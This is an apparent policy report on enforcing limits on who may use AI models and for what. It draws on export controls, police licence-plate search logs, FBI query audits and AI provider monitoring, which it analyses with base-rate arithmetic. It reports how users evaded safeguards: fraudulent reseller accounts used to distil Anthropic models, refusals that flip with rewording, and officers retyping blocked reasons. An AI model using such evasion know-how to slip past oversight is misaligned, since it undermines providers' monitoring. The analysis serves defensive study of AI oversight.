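Sophgo wasn't on the list, so checking its name would have found nothing. An inspector who visited Sophgo might have found a real office with real engineers. The strongest red flag was the chip's design. It was odd for a company with Sophgo's background to order so many very large chips suited to AI. TSMC had also made an earlier processor in the same Huawei series before the ban, but it may not have compared the two designs, and the rules at the time didn't require it to.

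The Bureau responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless there are specified grounds to think otherwise. For example, an approved designer can vouch for the chip, or a trusted packaging company can confirm that it has too few transistors to be restricted. The Bureau narrowed those options in November 2026 for designers that it hasn't approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The factory can rely on these checks instead of guessing who its customer's customer is, but small designers of harmless chips now bear the burden of proving it.

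### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most cited estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to start from known cases and judge how much of the trade those cases missed.

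In July 2025, the Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That figure is a minimum because it includes only deals the reporters could trace.

The Super Micro charges offer a rough check on both. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, then $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers containing 50,000 chips. This one alleged scheme would then involve five times the low end of the 2024 range, although it ran into 2025. The true number is probably well above 10,000 a year, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

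Heim's figure for the Sophgo design is about 20 times the median smuggling estimate. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's and TSMC made them over a longer period. Still, one mistaken approval at TSMC may have given China more chips than smugglers did in a year.

### When the customer rents the chips

A Chinese company that can rent advanced chips doesn't need to smuggle them. The existing rules already covered buyers as well as destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in guidance in May that an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips for its own data centre and sell computing time to a Chinese customer over the internet.

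The Bureau had tried to restrict some of this by purpose in May 2025, when it warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a customer would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese parties and that the models would be used in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre operator can rarely know this, because it sees which machines a customer has rented and how heavily they are used, but not what the finished model is for.

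Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the licence requirement no longer depends on purpose. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, exporters need a licence for advanced computing equipment used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for companies with American parents.

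In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen that happen before. The Bureau's officials will therefore have to apply wording that other people chose, including "significant".

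A rule based on headquarters and quantity is easier to enforce than one based on purpose, because an operator can look up a customer's parent company and already measures computing time for billing. But a Chinese-owned carmaker that wants to simulate crashes falls under the same requirement as a military contractor, which is a false deny unless the Bureau grants a licence. The rule could also produce false permits. A Chinese laboratory might stay below "significant" at every data centre by renting a little from each of 20, or hide that it is Chinese by renting through a Singaporean shell company. To catch a laboratory that splits its rentals, somebody would have to add up its use across competing operators, who have no reason to show each other their customer lists.

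China proposed its own controls in October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including certain models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

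The American rule treats remote use of chips much like shipping them, while the Chinese draft distinguishes remote use of a model from exporting it. There is a good practical reason for the Chinese distinction. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer, which it can't do once the customer has a copy. But until the company noticed, a foreign army could presumably get much the same help from the website as from a copy.

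### How AI providers vet their customers

Most people who use an AI model give the provider little more than an email address and a payment card. Providers check customers more closely when they want help with work that could be dangerous, especially in computer security and biology.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Under this programme, security specialists who prove their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with tasks such as finding weaknesses in software, and companies can apply on behalf of a whole team. Anthropic runs a similar verification programme. In April 2026 it also limited an especially capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. For biology, Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the filters that block dangerous questions, and OpenAI has offered a life-science research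 model only to organisations it has approved.

These programmes resemble licences in that the provider identifies the applicant, considers the stated purpose and grants access with conditions. The usual bans still apply. Like a visit to a warehouse, this vetting cannot rule out misuse, because a verified security tester can still attack a system without its owner's consent.

Vetting can still help a great deal when few applicants are dishonest and the dishonest ones tend to look different. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants are criminals, and identity checks turn away 90 of them along with 5 percent of the honest applicants. The share of criminals falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 accepted customers. The checks also wrongly refuse nearly 5,000 honest applicants, and these refusals probably fall most heavily on students, independent researchers and people in countries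 where documents are hard to verify.

Providers also exclude customers by region and ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it doesn't serve. OpenAI requires organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before they can use some of its more advanced models through its programming interface.

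Determined customers get around these bans. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own. They had bought access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one as Anthropic closed it. Shell companies are used in the same way in the chip trade, but a new account takes only minutes to open and needs no physical premises.

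### Which lessons apply to AI exclusions

Export officials can't recall a chip once a buyer has moved it. They can only refuse the next licence or try to prosecute someone, so they have to put most of their effort into the decision before the sale. A provider that runs its own model can change its decision at any time, so it can admit a customer on modest evidence, start with low limits and raise them as the customer's record grows, or close the account the same day a red flag appears. It also sees the customer's requests, whereas a chip exporter sees nothing after delivery. A provider gives up both advantages if it vets a customer once and then stops monitoring.

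A provider loses the advantages of hosting a model if the customer runs it on its own hardware. The provider is then in a worse position than a chip exporter, because the customer can duplicate the model and the copies have no serial numbers to look for. The decision before the sale therefore matters as much as it does for chips. Even when the provider hosts the model, cutting off access doesn't undo past use. An analyst, for example, would keep any table of names that the model had already produced.

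Three lessons from export controls apply in either case. The provider's contract should say what happens when a red flag appears, since a supplier that is allowed to take the customer's word indefinitely has a reason not to ask questions. A customer that refuses an inspection should face consequences. In October 2022 the Bureau announced that it would restrict foreign companies if their governments blocked a check for 60 days. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, although the end of pandemic travel limits probably helped. The provider also has to tell the people who use the system what the restrictions are. An agency whose lawyers have read the exclusion but whose analysts haven't is in the same position as the Indian company with the sales contract.

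Vetting also has to extend beyond the first buyer. Sophgo passed TSMC's vetting because TSMC checked its customer but not where the chips would end up. An AI provider that sells through a cloud company or a contractor needs to know who the end user is, and should require the reseller to find out.

Export controls are a poor guide when the provider knows who the customer is. An intelligence agency that licenses a model for foreign-intelligence work would pass any identity check. Checks for a hidden owner, a false address or a data centre with too little power would find nothing wrong. The provider can still limit accounts to offices whose work fits the contract, but every analyst there will be a vetted government employee, including one who wants the names of people at a rally. Someone has to ask about individual searches to tell that analyst from the others.

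## Requiring a reason for each use, with evidence from data sharing

A system can require users to type a reason before it runs each search. American police officers have done this for years when searching a network of licence-plate cameras operated by Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta. Outsiders have obtained many of the search logs through public records requests, so there is unusually good evidence of what people write when they have to give a reason.

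Flock's cameras photograph every passing car, and software stores the plate with the time and place. The network has more than 120,000 cameras and makes 20 billion scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An officer can enter a plate number without a warrant and see where the car has been, often for the past 30 days. Each police department decides which others may search its cameras, and many share nationwide.

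Several states exclude some uses of this data. Washington bars its police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. Illinois makes out-of-state agencies promise in writing not to use its data to enforce other states' laws on immigration or abortion. Deportation is mostly a civil matter in American law, so an officer in Washington can help federal agents find a drug trafficker but not someone who has overstayed a visa. The officer would run the same search in both cases, and the typed reason may be the only difference in the log.

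### What officers wrote

The first large disclosure came from Danville, Illinois, where anonymous researchers obtained the police department's log and gave it to reporters. The log included searches by officers across the country, because they could all search Danville's cameras. For 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, reporters searched the log for reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the deportation agency) and collected explanations from police departments. They found more than 4,000 lookups that police made for federal agents, sometimes as an informal favour, or that may have concerned immigration. ICE had no contract with Flock. The searches ran from June 2024 to early May 2025, according to NextShark's *ICE gained backdoor access to nationwide license plate camera network*.

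The 4,000 lookups were not all violations. Some states allow police to help ICE, and some of the cases may have been criminal. The count also leaves out any searches that officers ran on ICE's behalf but for which they gave the reason as "investigation".

For *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), the University of Washington Center for Human Rights sent records requests to 48 agencies in Washington state and reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions. It compared each agency's sharing settings with logs of who had searched its cameras. At least eight agencies had shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it to.

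The researchers could detect both kinds of access from the name of the agency that ran the search. But when a local officer searches on behalf of ICE, the log contains only the local officer's name, so the researchers could recognise these searches only if the officer had written something that revealed ICE's involvement. In May 2025, for example, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. The researchers considered these searches almost certainly illegal.

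Even an honest reason could leave it unclear whether a use was legal. Police in Kent, a suburb of Seattle, logged "HSI assist" as their reason, meaning Homeland Security Investigations. That agency traditionally pursued crimes such as trafficking, but in 2025 it reportedly moved about 90 percent of its investigators to deportation work. Helping it could be legal or illegal depending on the case, and the log has no details of the case.

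The New York study *Flock Favors*, published in August 2026 by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) and the civil rights group LatinoJustice PRLDEF, identified openly ICE-related searches by police in Nassau County and three other places. It also identified search patterns at two state agencies and one local department that suggest officers hid further immigration searches behind generic labels.

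An auditor with a log of both agencies' searches could look for plates that federal agents searched for with the reason "immigration" and that local police then searched for with the reason "investigation". Chance alone would produce few such matches. Suppose federal agents search for 500 plates in a month and a local department searches for 1,000, in a state with 10 million cars. If both chose plates at random, they would share an average of 500 × 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.05 plates, so even five matches would be remarkable. But police don't choose at random, and matches could also mean that both agencies were after the same burglar. To show that local police searched at federal agents' request, the auditor would need a case file or a message asking for the search. According to the University of Washington researchers, a local blog reported that federal agents had emailed police mailing lists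 in Washington to ask for searches, and that officers had run them.

Police who gave honest reasons have also revealed uses that no legislator had thought to ban. EFF analysed millions of searches and found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 in 15 months, over half of the department's total, to check whether pupils lived in the district. Police at 26 agencies had used the network for noise complaints.

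Publicity may make later labels less candid. After EFF asked one Ohio department about its school residency searches, the department said it would change how it documented them "to increase accountability" and avoid confusion. That could mean fuller records or just more careful wording. A poorly worded label can also make a proper search look improper. A North Carolina police chief told EFF that an investigator who wrote "Employment Background" had chosen his words poorly, and had been investigating a possible breach of a protective order that came up during a background check.

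In one Texas case, the logged reason for a search revealed more than the sheriff's public explanation. In May 2025, an officer searched cameras nationwide and wrote "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said deputies had been looking for a missing person out of concern for her safety. EFF found that a later sworn statement by the lead detective described a death investigation that followed a report of an abortion.

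### Missing and meaningless reasons

Many searches had no usable reason. The Austin Chronicle reported that, by the Austin, Texas, police's own count, more than 20 percent of searches in the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 had neither a case number nor a clear reason that the city's rules allowed. In the two quarters between, the figures were 11 and 16 percent. One council member called the city's safeguards some of the strongest in the nation, and police training was supposed to stress documenting the reason. The independent audit that the council received at the end of the trial period did not mention the problem.

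Austin's figures don't show how many of the undocumented searches were improper. An officer chasing a stolen car may have left the reason blank. The department refused to give the council details of the searches, saying this could harm active investigations, so nobody outside the department could find out.

*The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), published by EFF in September 2026, lists reasons police gave for searching camera data that were useless to an auditor. An officer in Goshen, Indiana, searched data from 82,413 cameras and wrote "idk" ("I don't know"). Another Indiana officer searched more than 19,000 cameras and wrote "LMAO", and a third officer wrote "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone". More than 6,300 searches at over 30 agencies gave "TBD" as the reason, according to Tech Times' *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His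 Reason* (2026).

Some of these officers may have had good grounds. "TBD" is a sensible entry if the department hasn't assigned a case number yet and somebody fills it in later. But the system returned the data whatever officers typed, so they could meet the requirement without giving a real reason. Several departments counselled officers or promised to investigate after EFF contacted them, which suggests that supervisors had not been reading the entries.

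### Flock's changes

Flock Safety first responded that its customers decide whom to share data with. In August 2025, after journalists found that the Border Patrol had been searching cameras in Colorado, the company admitted to limited trials with federal agencies. It conceded in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that it had "communicated poorly" and had not built separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused the trials.

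Flock also cut off outside access to cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia, as reported in 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool After ICE and Abortion Searches*. This restriction doesn't depend on people stating their purpose honestly. California bans its police from sharing plate data outside the state, and its attorney general wrote to 20 departments whose systems were open to outsiders. Nineteen changed their settings, according to Kaste (2025), in *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data*. The state is suing the other one. But local police can still run searches at a federal agent's request, and settings have not always matched actual access. Renton and Prosser, in Washington, listed no sharing with out-of-state organisations, yet their logs showed searches by the Border Patrol.

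Other changes did rely on the typed reason. In June 2025 Flock announced a tool to block searches if the officer typed a reason that the state had banned, and it later offered the tool to all police customers. According to the ACLU of Maine, officers quickly learned that they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes the logs, says that pop-up warnings suggested choosing another reason. A crude filter could also block a legitimate search, such as when an officer types "ice" in a methamphetamine case.

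The filter also kept useful evidence out of the log. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) presents it as an advantage that the platform does not "process, store, or log any prohibited queries". If an officer entered a plate with the reason "immigration", was blocked, and entered the same plate a minute later with the reason "investigation", the two entries together would be strong evidence of purpose laundering, but the log would contain only the second.

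In December 2025 Flock replaced the compulsory text box with a list of offences based on the FBI's categories for crime statistics. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) explains that officers must pick at least one offence, and that a written reason is optional unless they pick "Other". The company expected the list to make logs more consistent and easier to check.

The list prevents blank and joke entries, at least when officers pick a named offence. Many select "other" instead, according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026). As the ACLU of Maine pointed out, the list also makes false entries easier by supplying acceptable answers. An entry of "robbery" is no more likely to be true because the officer selected it from a list. A category also gives less detail than a candid sentence, and an officer who had to choose from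 a list of offences would not have entered "had an abortion, search for female".

Standard categories do let an auditor compare the reason with the size of the search. Van Pelt's *Disproportionate by Default* found that the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, had retrieved at least seven days of movements in more than half of its searches for welfare checks. Deputies checking on someone need to know where that person is now, and rarely where they were days earlier. Van Pelt suspected that the long histories may just reflect a default setting. Either way, an auditor can question them without showing that the stated purpose was false.

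In October 2025, Flock also began letting departments remove reasons and case numbers from the logs they publish, a change Thomas (2025) announced in *Policy Pulse*. The stated justification was that officers sometimes include sensitive details of active investigations. That is a real problem, but removing case numbers as well as reasons leaves outsiders with very little to check.

The most promising change is a compulsory case number. Langley (2026), who runs Flock, said in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the company would require one for every police search by the end of 2026. Officers will be able to skip it in an emergency, but an administrator will have to review the search. With a case number, a supervisor can open the file and check whether the plate belongs to anyone in the case.

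Officers can still enter a case number from an unrelated case. In July 2026 a sheriff's office in Florida arrested a detective who, investigators say, had used unrelated case numbers to disguise searches for her husband's ex-wife. An internal audit found the searches. Flock's new Audit Assistance tool looks for such misuse, including officers who search for one plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious. About a third of agencies had turned it on before Flock announced that it would become mandatory.

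Audit tools have helped to uncover misconduct. Police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after learning of misuse through Flock's audit function, Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported for the Associated Press. But in another case, an officer allegedly wrote "investigation" as the reason for searching for a former partner, and the department's reviewers missed the misuse. A victim found her plate number on Have I Been Flocked, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*.

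### The missing number

Nobody knows how often officers give a false reason. Let T be the true number of immigration searches in a log and h the share that officers labelled honestly. A researcher who counts the labels sees

observed labels = h × T

and has no way to work out T without knowing h. If the 4,000 lookups in the Danville log were all immigration searches and 80 percent of such searches had honest labels, there were 5,000 in total. If only 10 percent had honest labels, there were 40,000.

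The equation also shows why a fall in suspicious labels is poor evidence that a ban is working. Once a filter blocks the word "immigration", that label disappears from the log of completed searches, whether officers have stopped making immigration searches (T = 0) or still make them under another name (h = 0). A label's absence is weaker evidence when writing the label has worse consequences for the person searching.

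Known cases of abuse don't supply the missing number either. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that litigates against the cameras, has identified well over 100 incidents involving plate readers, including stalking and wrongful stops. That count includes only incidents that came to light, often because someone searched for the same plate repeatedly. An Idaho sheriff looked up his wife's plate about 152 times in one month and said he was testing the system's reliability, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife’s vehicle*. An officer who gave a false reason for a single search would be much harder to notice.

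Estimating h would require taking a random sample of searches and comparing the reason given for each with the case file. Flock cannot do this alone because the police hold the files. Neither Flock nor its critics have published such a comparison, so no one has measured whether officers became more truthful after the drop-down list was introduced.

### FBI searches for Americans

The FBI has published compliance rates for a similar system under Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Before the National Security Agency targets someone, an analyst has to record why the person appears to be a foreigner outside the United States and what intelligence the agency expects to get. Justice Department lawyers review these records afterwards. Some targets write to Americans, so the data also contains Americans' messages.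 FBI agents can search part of the data for a particular American.

In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found the FBI's search rules inadequate, partly because agents did not have to write down why a search was likely to find what the rules allowed. The FBI then began asking agents for a reason before they could read the results, but it let them choose a common, prewritten one. In autumn 2021 it started requiring agents to write a reason specific to the case. Flock made the opposite change four years later, from a text box to a drop-down list.

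The number of search terms associated with Americans fell from about 2.96 million in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 the next year, 57,094 the year after that, and 5,518 in the year to November 2024, according to the intelligence community's transparency reports. An internal FBI audit found that 82 percent of searches complied with the rules before the reforms and 96 percent did afterwards.

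Written reasons explain only part of the improvement. In 2021 the FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more search terms. About 1.9 million of the 2021 search terms came from large batches concerning possible victims of foreign hackers. The audit's "after" period began in July 2021, before agents had to write case-specific reasons. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance.

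The text did give reviewers something to test. The surveillance court's April 2022 opinion describes an analyst who ran a batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department lawyers concluded that only eight of the search terms had enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. The analyst's reason may well have been sincere, but it applied to the campaign and not to each donor. Similarly, an agency might justify searching everyone at a rally because one foreign contact may have attended.

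Requiring a reason also fails when the system doesn't record a search as a search. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that one FBI tool had let agents filter collected messages by participant without the system recording this as a query. Agents could therefore have looked up an American without giving a reason, and the count of 5,518 may be too low.

### Emergency overrides in hospitals

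An FBI reviewer can read a good sample of a few thousand reasons, but hospitals produce far more. Many hospitals let staff open records outside their normal permissions if they give a reason, because an unconscious patient could die if their record stayed locked. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined how staff in central Norway used such an override.

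In one month, staff used the override more than 295,000 times, on over half of about 99,000 patients. About 43 percent of the roughly 12,000 users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the override was too common to count as an exception. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and many of the reasons in it were standard or uninformative. Even at one minute per entry, reading a month's overrides would take about 4,900 hours, or a month of full-time work for around 30 people.

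Most of the staff were presumably doing their jobs. The normal permissions didn't match the way they worked, so they had to override the permissions to treat patients. Someone reading a neighbour's record out of curiosity could hide among the routine entries. Røstad and Edsberg found the informative reasons more useful as a guide to which kinds of access the hospital should permit without an override. That would leave few enough exceptions for somebody to read. Similarly, if officers use Flock's emergency bypass for a tenth of their searches, administrators will probably approve the reviews without looking.

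### Tax records for immigration enforcement

Agencies also declare purposes to each other when they request data. In April 2025 the US Treasury, which includes the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), agreed to give ICE the addresses of certain taxpayers. Tax law generally keeps such information secret but makes an exception for criminal investigations. To use the exception, an agency must provide the taxpayer's name and address, explain why the information is relevant, and have officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. Ordinary deportation cases do not qualify because they are civil, so ICE relied on a law that makes it a crime to wilfully stay in the country after a final order to leave.

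In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to block the agreement because its terms, including its stated purpose, followed the statute. An appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026.

In practice, ICE used the agreement to ask for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS supplied around 47,000. In November another judge in the same court halted the sharing. ICE had named a single official as personally and directly engaged in all 1.28 million investigations, which the judge found implausible. Many of the requests also gave no usable address for the taxpayer. The judge later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by disclosing addresses without making sure that ICE had supplied one first. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the data.

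The courts could test the declared purpose without knowing what ICE officials privately intended. They could compare it with the number of officers and look for an address in each request. Congress had required facts that a genuine investigator would normally have, so their absence was evidence against the declared purpose. But the IRS had accepted the requests without those facts and handed over the addresses before the courts ruled.

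### What to ask of AI users

Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to search a file of phone locations and must give the AI provider a reason for each search. If an analyst can simply write "foreign intelligence", the requirement enforces almost nothing, because the agency's contract already limits the analyst to foreign intelligence. A drop-down list of reasons would have the same weakness.

The reason should be specific enough for someone to prove it false. "Device seen at the naval base on 3 March, case 1142" is specific enough, because an inspector could open case 1142 and look for the device. An analyst who wanted the names of people at the rally would have to invent a fact about each phone or cite an unrelated case. A false entry would also make later proceedings against the analyst easier. The lawyers in *Maracich v. Spears* revealed their purpose in their own letters, and a written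 reason would be a comparable record of an analyst's stated purpose.

The provider can do some of the checking without the agency's files. It can compare the reason with the scope of the request, as van Pelt did with welfare checks, and ask why a case about three officers requires 4,000 names. It can also look for one person's records under several case numbers. If it refuses a request because of the stated reason, it should keep the refused version so that an auditor can see whether the analyst tried again with a more acceptable reason. Automated monitoring can do this for large numbers of requests, but a stated reason alone should not be enough to gain access to the model.

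A provider can rely much less on a declared purpose when it comes from an anonymous member of the public. If someone tells a chatbot that they are a nurse or a security tester, the provider has no case file to check. The statement may help an honest user get a more suitable answer, but a dishonest user can make it just as easily. For requests where a lie could do serious harm, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or the system owner's permission for a security test.

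Requiring reasons takes up honest users' time, so the provider should ask only where the answer could change what someone does. If the agency's analysts run 10,000 searches a month and spend 30 seconds on each reason, they will spend about 83 hours typing. An inspector who picked 200 of those searches at random and spent 20 minutes comparing each with its case file would need about 67 hours. If the agency accepts the typing but won't fund the inspector, it won't know how many of the reasons in its log are true.

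## Monitoring requests and accounts

A provider that runs a model on its own servers receives everything a user types and the model writes back, so it can compare the user's declared purpose with what they do. Providers mainly rely on training the model to refuse, running classifiers, summarising each account's activity and having staff investigate.

### What each method can detect

A model trained to refuse banned uses identifies them from the conversation, so it can catch users who state or clearly imply a banned purpose. It will probably refuse if an intelligence analyst asks for the names of everyone at a rally in Ohio so that the agency can watch them. But if the analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks who owns the phones, the conversation contains much less evidence of the purpose.

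Whether a model refuses a request can depend on wording alone. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The model fully answered the request phrased like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

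A *classifier* is a separate program, often a small AI model, that scores text for signs of a banned use. The provider can run one on requests and another on the model's answers, then block whatever scores too high or send it to a reviewer. Classifiers use little enough computing power to run on all traffic. They can detect phone location records or code that collects people's social media profiles, but they can't determine why someone wants the code.

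Monitoring works best when the banned material is recognisable in itself. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 84 percent came from comparing uploads with *hashes*, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This method can't detect a list of protesters, because no such fingerprint exists for one.

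A summary of an account covers many conversations, so it can show what a user did before and after a request. If an analyst sends several routine requests that together link phones to names, a summary can show that the requests are steps in one job. Anthropic wrote a summary for each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations.

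Investigators can also look beyond the provider's own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how staff matched tactics that one user had described to ChatGPT with real online activity against dissidents and critics of China around the world. Investigators can also follow up tips, but their work is slow and expensive, so the accounts they read have to be selected by other means.

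### Judging the output instead of the intent

Because users can hide their intent, OpenAI began training its models to pay more attention to what an answer would contain. Yuan and colleagues call this approach *safe completion*. The model first learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing while suggesting an alternative. In a second stage, OpenAI scores each answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with

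r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to the fireworks question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, so its reward, the product of the two, is 0.09. An answer that points to fireworks standards and the manufacturer's data scores 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. With these invented scores, the model would learn to give the second answer.

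An answer to a request about crime counts as unsafe if it would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work but may not give usable instructions. But if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and did about as well as the other version on openly malicious ones. OpenAI's own policies defined what counted as safe, so the experiment measured how well the models followed them.

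The method works when more detailed answers are more harmful. A general account of how explosives work can satisfy a student without helping a bomber much. But an agency that needs the names of foreign officers gets little from a general account of how to link phones to names.

Safe completion also can't distinguish between two purposes that produce the same exchange. The scoring models are given only the prompt and the final answer, so the same table earns the same reward whether the analyst is looking for naval officers or protesters. The model would refuse both analysts under a strict privacy policy and help both under a loose one. Code that merges two tables is harmless under almost any interpretation, so the model would write it.

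Later research has tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it towards explaining its refusals and offering alternatives. Although this wouldn't make refusals more accurate, it could make mistaken ones less harmful. For instance, the model could tell a wrongly refused analyst which office could approve the search.

### Why most alarms are false

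Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the banned use is rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 serve the banned use. If its classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it produces 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

The share of alarms that are right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of requests that serve the excluded use, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of other requests that it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.00001, d is 0.9 and f is 0.001, so just under 0.9 percent of alarms are right.

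That calculation assumes that all permitted requests are equally easy to recognise as permitted. In practice, some look very much like the banned use. Suppose they make up 1 percent of traffic and the detector flags 20 percent of them:

| Kind of request | Requests a day | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded use | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Permitted work that looks similar | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
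| Everything else | 9,899,900 | 0.1% | about 9,900 |

Only about 0.3 percent of alarms are now correct. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the provider would need about 2,500 reviewer hours a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers, to find 90 prohibited requests. If it blocked every flagged request automatically, it would wrongly refuse about 330 requests for each one it correctly refused.

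Catching more of the banned requests barely helps, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 0.33 percent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms matters far more, but this is hardest for permitted work that resembles the banned use. The provider could have a slower, more careful model check every alarm. If this check removed 99 percent of the false alarms from ordinary traffic but couldn't separate the similar work from the banned use, about 20,000 false alarms would remain, and under half a percent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

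For half the alarms to be right, the detector could raise only 90 false ones a day. Even if it never flagged ordinary traffic, it could flag at most 0.09 percent of the permitted work that resembles the banned use, instead of 20 percent. To do that, it would need information that a single request rarely contains.

### From requests to accounts

Judging whole accounts can help, because a person pursuing a banned purpose usually sends more than one request. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each. Ten accounts send all 100 banned requests, and 10,000 accounts send only requests for the similar permitted work. The provider reviews an account only if the detector flags at least seven of its ten requests.

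If the detector's errors are independent, it will select an account that breaks the rule about 98.7 percent of the time, a similar but permitted account about 0.09 percent of the time, and an ordinary account almost never. Reviewers would then look at about ten accounts that broke the rule and nine that didn't, so more than half of the alarms would be right, compared with 0.3 percent before.

Counting flags removes random mistakes but does little about systematic ones, and real errors are rarely independent. An analyst who works on foreign officers' phones may send the same kind of request all day, and a detector that misclassifies one will probably misclassify most of them. In the worst case, the 20 percent error rate comes from 2,000 accounts that the detector wrongly flags every time. All 2,000 would reach the threshold, and only about 0.5 percent of alarms would be correct.

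An account is more informative when it includes paperwork, which people who use a chatbot for their work often have it do too, because paperwork tends to describe the purpose of the work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI learned far more from those reports than from the refused request. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that had ChatGPT polish work reports containing details of its operational security.

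A detector for banned requests would normally allow a request to edit a status report, because that is ordinary office work, but an investigator who read all of the account's requests would notice what the report was about.

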